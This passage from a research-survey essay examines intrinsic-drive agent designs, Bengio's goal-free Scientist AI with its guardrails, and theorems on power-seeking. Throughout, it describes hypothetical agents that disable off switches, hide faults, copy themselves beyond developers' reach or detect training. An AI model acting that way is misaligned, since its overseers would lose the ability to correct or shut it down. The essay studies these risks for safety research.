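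User feedback would probably deal with the paint shaker. The user would notice and complain, and the system would then give less weight to steps. Correction works when people can see the failure, the failure does no lasting damage, and the agent doesn't interfere. Byrnes expects developers to keep fixing problems this way for some time, and to make a lot of money doing so. He worries about an agent good enough at planning to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide the problem until it had copied itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach.

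He doesn't think adjustable weights would make the agent safe. He imagines a reward built from a hundred signals and calls the range of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks a sufficiently capable agent that maximised any of them would be dangerous. He offers examples but no proof. The danger also depends heavily on what the agent can do, since a program that can only suggest exercises can't threaten anyone.

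One way to limit the danger is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. An agent with that reward gains little from a five-year plan to take control. But Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue long-term goals, and Byrnes agrees that very capable AI probably needs to pursue them.

Even a good reward might not produce the intended goals. An agent of this kind compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the reward itself. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though the brain would reward it. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the reward. We approve of this in people, but an AI could protect its existing aims from an improved reward in the same way. LeCun's design has a similar weakness, because the critic keeps learning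 even though the intrinsic cost is fixed.

Today's language models are a poor guide to this dispute. Byrnes takes their apparent niceness as some evidence that they are nice, because they pick up their behaviour from human writing. He doesn't think the same would hold for agents that learned mostly from their own experience. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects reward failures to become a serious problem again with such agents, because their developers will write the rewards in code, not in ordinary language. But Silver and Sutton's reward network takes a user's words as input, so it isn't quite a hand-written formula. Someone still has to decide what the network learns from, though, and an agent can exploit that choice too. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now building a system that learns from its own experience, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering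 with Ineffable Intelligence*.

### Kindness as a drive

A designer could also try to make kindness an intrinsic motive, alongside curiosity or empowerment. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, worries that a model with a selfish intrinsic drive that is also trained to please people might learn to appear selfless while secretly seeking power. He therefore proposes a drive to maximise another individual's reward, which he calls kindness.

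The difficulty is that the model doesn't know what the other person finds rewarding. Hewson's solution is to let it use itself as a guide. In a conversation, the training would work like this:

1. The model replies to a message from a person.
2. It then writes the person's next message itself, as a guess at how they would respond.
3. The program swaps the names in the conversation, so that the person's message appears to be the model's own.
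4. The program scores the exchange from that point of view, using the model's usual rewards, and trains the model to raise the score.

The method needs no new human ratings, so developers could apply it to a very large number of conversations. It also has the right goal, since a model that succeeded would benefit when other people get what they want.

Hewson acknowledges that the model has to assume other people share its rewards, which "will be far from the truth". A very curious model might offer a difficult puzzle to someone who wants to sleep. The usual rewards also include human ratings of the quality of an assistant's messages. When the model applies those ratings to a person's simulated reply, a polite reply may score well even if the model has just misled that person.

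Another gap Hewson identifies is that the drive covers only the person in the conversation. If that person asks for help in harming someone else, kindness as Hewson defines it favours helping. He reports no experiments. A model that became very good at raising someone's reward could also do so with drugs or flattery, as Byrnes fears.

### Drives that can be satisfied

People stop eating when they are full. A homeostatic drive works like this. It pushes the agent towards a set level of something and gives no further reward once the agent gets there. LeCun's battery term is a simple example. If the set level is $x^{*}$ and the agent currently has $x$, the cost could be the shortfall:

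$$C(x) = \max(0,\; x^{*} - x)$$

The idea applies to curiosity too. If the agent in the water example is satisfied with the 3 bits a day it gets from watching the town, it gains nothing from interfering with the water supply. If it needs 5 bits a day, watching leaves it 2 bits short, so it has to find something else to learn or cut off the water.

An empowerment-driven agent could have a set level as well. Suppose it wants at least 2 bits, and there is again a 0.25 chance that a person switches it off:

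| Situation | Empowerment | Shortfall | Does disabling the switch help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, switch works | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | Yes |
| Seven outcomes, switch works | 2.11 bits | 0 | No |
| Seven outcomes, chance of switch-off rises to 0.5 | 1.40 bits | 0.6 bits | Yes |

An agent that maximised empowerment would have an incentive to disable the switch in all three cases. The homeostatic agent leaves the switch alone in one case, but only while the agent has plenty of options and people rarely use the switch. The agent becomes dangerous when its needs go unmet, and people are most likely to start using the switch more often when something has gone wrong.

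An agent with a full battery today may still want to guarantee a full battery tomorrow, and Byrnes gives this as the reason for a "hungry" AI to seek control over its power supply. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will recharge it, a spare battery reduces the expected shortfall, and a second spare reduces it a little more. Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips for much the same reason. A designer could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of having enough, or to consider only the next hour. Either limit removes most of the incentive to stockpile, provided the agent's estimates are accurate.

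Homeostatic drives also make an agent less ambitious, which is a disadvantage if someone wants it to discover as much as possible. These drives don't specify how the agent should treat people while it is still trying to meet its needs, so designers would have to combine them with something like kindness or a penalty for unsafe actions.

### Making people powerful instead

Daniel Polani, who helped introduce empowerment in 2005, and Christoph Salge, who later worked on the measure, have explored having an agent increase a person's empowerment rather than its own. The agent would try to increase how much the person's actions can affect the world, without having to guess the person's goals. A robot with this objective would open doors and clear obstacles wherever the person wanted to go, and it would have a reason not to lock them in, because that would reduce their options.

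That reason covers only the people in the objective. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to a bystander. In its simulations, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective includes the bystander.

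Yang and colleagues measured empowerment by how much a person's actual actions revealed about where things ended up, instead of taking the maximum over all possible ways of acting. They said that the assistant disempowered the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each set of abilities, with these results:

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, inferring the user's goal |
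|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them wouldn't help the user. Goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest these assistants treated the bystander as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistants already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to interfere.

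The 96% result is striking, but most of the others are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or hurt the bystander would score about 50%. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box scored below that. A random assistant is also an odd baseline, because it will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it often enough chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose it takes ten more such actions than the random assistant, each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, and its other behaviour restores at most 2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, but it explains why one assistant can disempower the bystander in a room where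 another does not.

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher share than in the main experiment, so these layouts were probably not typical. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander became more empowered in 52% of the 106 and showed no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

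### Sharing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for whole populations. They measure a person's power by the goals the person could reach, not by how much information their actions carry. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. The power of person $h$ is

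$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h(g)$ is roughly the chance that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted to, with a discount for delay. They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

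This measure allows for human mistakes, unlike ordinary empowerment. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation first, the figure rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because the added delay outweighs the benefit, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

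One less appealing result is that the robot's ideal menu is still long, even though the robot avoids overwhelming people with options. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who would pick the right item from a menu of ten 69% of the time gets a menu of 19, from which they pick correctly only 53% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the robot always adds options until people get what they want only slightly more than half the time. A higher $\zeta$ would shorten the menu.

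To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. Take two people with 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however powerful the other person becomes. The robot therefore has no reason to make the trade.

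With three people, this protection fails. If one person drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, which the robot prefers. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people who start with 1 bit each. Protecting someone against gains by a million others would take a $\xi$ of about 20, and against gains by eight billion, about 33. At that level, gains for everyone else would hardly count as long as anyone had no choices at all.

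In 2025 they tested the earlier version in a small grid world, where a locked door kept a person from reaching their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that the objective can produce useful behaviour, but the robot had no opportunity to help one person at another's expense, and nobody tried to switch it off. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

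Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that the off switch would still be a problem. They give the robot a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. It usually lets people pause it, unless they would do so very often or depend on it heavily. In most cases, though, it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gives people. It therefore protects itself to preserve other people's options, rather than its own as the machine in the earlier switch example did.

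The robot might also gain power faster than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased human power by the robot's measure. But that measure depends on the robot's world model, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking". They want the robot to favour better actions without always choosing the one with the highest score, in case the measure misses something important, and they call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the approach.

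They also suggest making the robot assume that it could break down at any time and start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. It would then have reason to keep people from depending on it too much. People who could manage well without the robot would lose little if someone destroyed it, so it should also have less reason to disable the button.

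## The view that AI should be built without goals

Heitzig and Potham found that even a robot whose only goal is to give people more options may disable its own destroy button. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build AI that has no goals to protect, which he calls Scientist AI. He and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate how likely things are, but take no actions in the world beyond answering questions.

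### Theories first, then answers

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. For data $D$, theories $T$, a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the standard form of this calculation is

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}, \qquad P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

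where $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the theory. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight.

Suppose two theories fit everything known about a pair of cleaning products equally well. The shorter one implies that mixing the products is harmless. The other is three bits longer and implies a 90% chance of toxic gas. The longer theory gets one eighth of the shorter one's weight, or 1/9 of the total, so the system's output is a 10% chance of gas. Ordinary training often leaves a network with only one explanation, and a network left with the shorter theory would predict no danger.

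Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate that average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the relevant methods only in narrow domains with short theories.

Much of the Scientist AI's training data would be text, which can contain mistakes and lies. A chatbot first learns to continue text as a person would, which Bengio thinks also teaches it human drives such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI's data would instead record who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so on a certain date, and the system would estimate separately whether the product is safe. If its initial estimate is 70%, and companies make this claim about 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones, the claim raises the estimate only to 73%.

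This leaves few statements marked as facts in the data. The training therefore always includes "X is true" among the possible explanations for "someone wrote X", so the system has to estimate the truth of every claim it reads. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of such unobserved statements would drift during training. He suggested testing whether they still matched ordinary usage.

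### Objectives and goals

Bengio and colleagues say dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and tries to remove the preference.

Yann LeCun takes nearly the opposite approach, with a design that gives the agent a fixed list of quantities to minimize. His startup, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that observe and interact with the physical environment, according to Fortune (2025). In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that many AI researchers, including Bengio, couldn't imagine how to make superintelligent systems safe, but he thought hard-wired objectives would make them safe.

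Scientist AI is trained to minimise a measure of error, but Bengio and colleagues distinguish this training objective from a goal. A network that learns to recognise tumours by minimising its errors on a fixed set of scans doesn't come to prefer a world with more or fewer tumours as a result. They do count a classifier as having a preference if its designer artificially gives one answer twice the weight of another.

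The distinction holds only if the training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. Suppose a forecasting system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If it publishes 5%, the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 98%, customers panic and the chance becomes 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a smaller expected squared error, 0.02 compared with 0.05. A system that learned from the errors of its published forecasts could therefore learn to cause bank runs.

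*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a requirement called consequence-invariance, which prevents the effects of a system's predictions from shaping its training. The system trains on a fixed dataset, and no one may choose between versions of it based on what happened after release. It can still predict what would follow from publishing a forecast of 5% or one of 98%. Separate code, which people can inspect, then chooses between the forecasts using a stated rule. A curious agent differs because its reward depends on its actions.

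That answers the objection about objectives, but LeCun also wants machines that do things, and a system that only gives probabilities can't carry a pan of water to the table. It would have to be useful in other ways, such as forecasting, suggesting hypotheses or checking the actions of machines that can do such tasks.

### Checking another system's actions

A system without goals could act as a guardrail for one that has them. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. In the 2026 design, it blocks the action if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

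$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{wait}}}{1-p_{\text{wait}}} > \alpha$$

*AI Safety* uses the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. With invented probabilities of a serious failure and a threshold of 1, the guardrail would decide as follows:

| Patch | Chance of failure without it | Chance of failure with it | Difference in log-odds | Decision |
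|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Allow |
| Risky | 1% | 20% | 3.21 | Block |
| For a system already close to failure | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Allow |

The last row shows a weakness of a purely relative test. The patch adds ten percentage points of risk, far more than the routine one, but passes because the situation was already bad. A designer might want a separate limit on added risk.

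The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, so the problem of specifying human values remains. Bengio thinks people should set the limits, preferably through democratic decisions. Averaging over theories helps somewhat when the instructions are vague, because the guardrail can block an action even if only one plausible reading of them makes it dangerous.

An agent that searches through enough actions may still find a harmful one that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the guardrail should also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That should catch some mistakes, but not wrong answers that the guardrail rates as reliable.

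### Why Bengio would rather not repair the drives

Bengio's main reason for wanting AI without goals is that trying to fix a system's faults may only teach it to hide them. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, he compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever drivers might hack the detectors. He would prefer a driver who believes that God is always watching. But that driver still wants to get somewhere, so the comparison fits an honest agent better than a machine with no goals.

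Some evidence suggests that models can notice what is being done to them. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, lists a study in which Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could pick out the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One disturbance resembles a technique that developers use in training, so Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues discuss whether a model could learn to tell training from ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show that any model behaves differently as a result.

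More computing power may also make a badly specified agent behave worse, because the agent can find more ways to exploit an error in its reward. It should make a predictor like Scientist AI more accurate, because the training has one correct answer to each question, given the system's data and starting assumptions. But if the data contain no sign of a hazard, that answer may still be that a hazardous action is safe.

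Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has no proof the companies' fixes will fail. He thinks even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable and wants researchers to try several approaches. That is a good reason to fund Scientist AI, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI is safer.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. By late 2026 it had published a non-technical overview and a formal safety case for the predictor, but no full-scale Scientist AI. The safety case is the 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. Its main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

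$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by luck. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a random player wins about once in $10^{200}$ games.

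But training can find extremely rare programs if it pushes towards them, as it does when it rewards winning at Go. The result therefore depends on $C$ staying small. Consequence-invariance removes the obvious push towards danger. The paper argues that any remaining push would be accidental and weak, but it assumes this without proving it. It also states what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished method.

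LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero also proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

Larger tests need computing power, and in July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated some for training and evaluating the main components, according to LawZero (2026). Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system as large as the leading companies' models would cost billions. Critics told him such a system might arrive too late to matter. Bengio later told CBS News that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show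 that a different training method can avoid producing systems that cheat and hide their cheating.

### Whether learning about the world requires acting in it

A system that never acts may be unable to learn what causes what. Suppose a building's records show that a fan runs whenever a lamp is lit. Either the lamp's circuit powers the fan, or the fan's circuit powers the lamp. Both theories predict the same records, so if they are equally simple, Scientist AI will still give each a 50% chance after a million entries. Someone could find out at once by switching off the fan, because the lamp would go out only if the fan's circuit powered it.

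Sometimes the records already contain what amounts to an experiment. If the fan once broke down and the lamp stayed on, the system can work out the answer without touching anything. Scientific papers also describe many deliberate experiments. Ai2's *Theorizer* (2026) is meant to turn thousands of papers into scientific laws, but this approach won't help with questions that nobody has investigated.

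An AI system without goals could suggest an experiment and leave people to decide whether to run it. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't need an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the 2026 design, the results of using the system's predictions can be added only to the training data of a later version. Someone has to run the experiments, but the system that learns from the results doesn't need a drive to act.

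The suggestions could still be dangerous. A simple ranking of experiments by how much information they should yield would again put cutting off a town's water above watching the town. A person or a guardrail now has to approve the experiment first, so the town's safety depends on how good that check is.

Waiting for approval also slows research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funder ARIA, describes systems that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. One of them, Albert, has an "explorer" that uses laboratory tools, a "theorist" that suggests hypotheses and a "director" that chooses what to test next (ARIA, 2026). A system that ran one experiment an hour would complete 720 in 30 days, while one limited to a single experiment per daily approval would complete 30. Laboratories will be tempted to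 let such systems run without waiting for approval.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could also remove the wait by putting each result into the next question:

1. The user asks which action is most likely to achieve a goal.
2. A program carries out that action.
3. The program adds what happened to the question and asks again.

The predictor still has no goal, but the system as a whole does, so the usual instrumental reasons to seek power apply to that system. Suppose the goal is to keep a factory running for a year. The predictor might give a 90% chance of success to a plan that leaves the off switch working and 97% to one that disables it, and the program would choose the second plan.

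Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to check the questions and answers, along with security measures and laws. Bengio now plans to build an agent this way deliberately. He told 80,000 Hours that one could ask for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the plan that leaves the switch alone is 99% likely to be safe, the other plan is 10% likely to be safe, and safety is independent of success, their chances of achieving both goals are 89% and about 10%, respectively. The program would then leave the switch alone, provided the safety goal covers switches.

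He believes the mathematics behind the predictor's safety case can be extended to such an agent. The published case doesn't do this, and in July 2026 LawZero described agents as a subject of current research.

In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, published when LawZero launched, Bengio said people could benefit from AI without agents. But he had already suggested in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) that non-agentic AI might be a path towards safe agents. By 2026, he was proposing to keep goals out of the predictor and add them in a layer that people can inspect, because businesses and governments want systems that act.

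Someone who controls the system could still remove the guardrail. Bengio accepts that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could do so, or could tell the AI to fend for itself. He therefore also wants international agreements on how countries develop and use advanced AI.

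## Does a drive to explore or control imply taking power from people?

If an agent's goals never set it against people, designers would have less need to limit those goals or leave them out. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal could set an agent against people. Later researchers turned their argument into theorems, and philosophers have questioned how much the theorems show. When an agent is driven by curiosity or empowerment, we also know what it is rewarded for, so we can work out case by case whether it gains anything from controlling people.

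### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers the rewards an agent might have in a given environment and compares how many of them favour each choice. It does not study any particular agent.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters room A and can never leave. If it goes right, it reaches a hub with doors to rooms B, C and D, which it can never leave either once it has entered. Each room gives a fixed reward for every moment the agent spends there, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the four rewards are independent random numbers from the same range, each room is equally likely to be the best one, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. If room A stands for being switched off, an agent with a random reward will avoid being switched off in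 three cases out of four.

The same thing happens without random draws. Take any four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the hub. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one choice gives the agent a copy of all the options that another choice gives, then at least as many reassignments favour the first choice as favour the second. (Some further conditions apply to which places the agent can reach later.)

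They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to get reward from there:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^{*}_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't affect its reward there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

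More power doesn't always make a choice better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. The second action is optimal twice as often because the higher-power state is a detour for most rewards.

The theorem also covers only agents that act optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents act optimally. Their version instead requires that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If every setting that sends the agent to room A has three distinct variants that send it through the hub, at least three times as many settings send it through the hub as to room A. A procedure that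 goes left whatever the setting can't be redirected, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

Neither theorem is about people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that look far enough ahead will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they say researchers don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power from others. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

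### Why curiosity is not a random reward

Designers who build in curiosity choose the reward rather than drawing it at random. Suppose room A contains a television showing static and the other three rooms are bare. An agent rewarded for prediction error will always go left to room A, even though the hub offers more options, and even if it could never do anything else afterward.

The original theorem also assumes that each state has a fixed reward, but a curious agent gets less reward from a state once it is familiar. A researcher could treat what the agent has learned as part of the state, but that makes the environment far more complicated. Someone would then have to show that the options available after one choice still include a copy of those available after the other.

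The theorems fit autotelic agents better, because changing such an agent's goal changes what it does. Suppose the agent will soon pick one of the four rooms as its goal, each equally likely, but has to move before it picks. If it cares now about its later goals, it should go to the hub. In practice, the rooms often wouldn't be equally likely, because many goal-sampling rules favour goals at which the agent is improving.

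A curious agent can gain power without seeking it. Turner and colleagues point out that nobody would say a lottery player has the power to win if the player doesn't know which ticket to choose, even though some ticket would win. In one of their examples, an agent starts out not knowing how to reach any of five possible end states and acts at random. It then learns how to reach three of them, and later all five. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.83. Exploring has made the agent better able to achieve whatever it might later want, including things its designers wouldn't like.

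A trained agent may also not pursue its reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues this about common training methods in which the reward adjusts the policy directly. On this view, the reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the agent need not come to care about the reward itself. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys ended up collecting keys and ignoring chests when there were plenty of keys. An agent trained with a curiosity reward might likewise learn a habit, such as opening doors, and keep doing it even when there is nothing behind them. It would then have less reason to defend its future learning than an agent that planned to maximise that learning.

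### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent if all we know about its goals is that it has some. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores every outcome and picks the option with the highest average score. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

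If one option offers everything another does and more, a randomly selected agent is more likely to choose it. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as more power than death, because a living agent could also do nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it.

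Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no ranking of options by power can always predict which one an agent will choose. In his example, an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

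| Agent | Expected score if it rules out one outcome | Expected score if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they have can't tell which option it will see as more powerful.

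The argument that agents will seek power is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of almost complete control. Suppose an attempt to take control gives an agent its best outcome (worth 1) if it succeeds and its worst (worth 0) if it fails. The hard-to-please agent, which can otherwise expect 0.5, gains from trying if its chance of success is above 50%. The easy-to-please agent gains nothing, because it can already get 1. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less useful for predicting behaviour in a world where many agents hold power and none can hope for complete control.

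He also explains why one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms but would accept any other topping one of them suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. If they instead wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

A self-directed robot that wants to explore an empty quarry doesn't need to take anything from people who have no use for the quarry. The robot comes into conflict with them if they want the quarry too, or want to switch it off while it is still exploring. Turner and colleagues cite work on two-player games in which an agent that minimises the human player's empowerment behaves like an adversary. An agent that maximises its own empowerment would behave similarly whenever the player's options conflicted with its own.

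### Useful for a goal, but not necessarily pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to take over the world.

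This is a good objection to predictions about agents with many values, but a weaker one to predictions about an agent driven only by curiosity, which has no concern for others that could hold it back.

Thorstad supports his case with language models, which understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is some evidence that a system trained on human writing won't interpret an instruction in a monstrous way, although an agent may not act as a chatbot says it would. We can infer little from this test about an agent that has learned only from its own curiosity in a simulated world.

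He objects to the theorem itself because its result depends on how we count states. He imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most rewards favour Dreamland. In the fork example, suppose we divide room A into ten rooms, each with its own random reward. Going left is now optimal 10 times in 13, or 77% of the time, instead of 25%.

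Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, but then we can't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

The second reply seems right for curious agents. An agent rewarded for information gain would soon have nothing to learn from counting sheep, however many there were, so it would lose interest in Dreamland. We can infer this from its drive, without counting the rewards it might have had. This supports Thorstad's criticism of the counting method, but it doesn't make the agent safe.

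He also doubts that reshuffling rewards shows what could easily have happened. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would have robbed her if their values had been swapped, but few people came close to having those values. Similarly, designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems can't establish how often training produces a reward or goal that encourages it, which is what matters for a trained agent.

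Thorstad's last objection is that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity. He cites Gallow's finding that an agent that likes to keep its options open might prefer to leave people in charge of their own affairs, since removing them would leave fewer agents to interact with. But an agent that disables its off switch has already taken an important power from people, because they have lost control of that agent even if it does nothing else.

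### Rewards that make an agent seek or avoid death

A choice as minor as writing rewards as positive or negative numbers can affect whether an agent defends itself. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study this in AIXI and related ideal agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent will die and observe nothing more.

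They prove that such an agent behaves as if death gave a reward of zero forever. An ideal agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and it has something to gain by staying alive. If its rewards are always negative, it will choose certain immediate death whenever it can.

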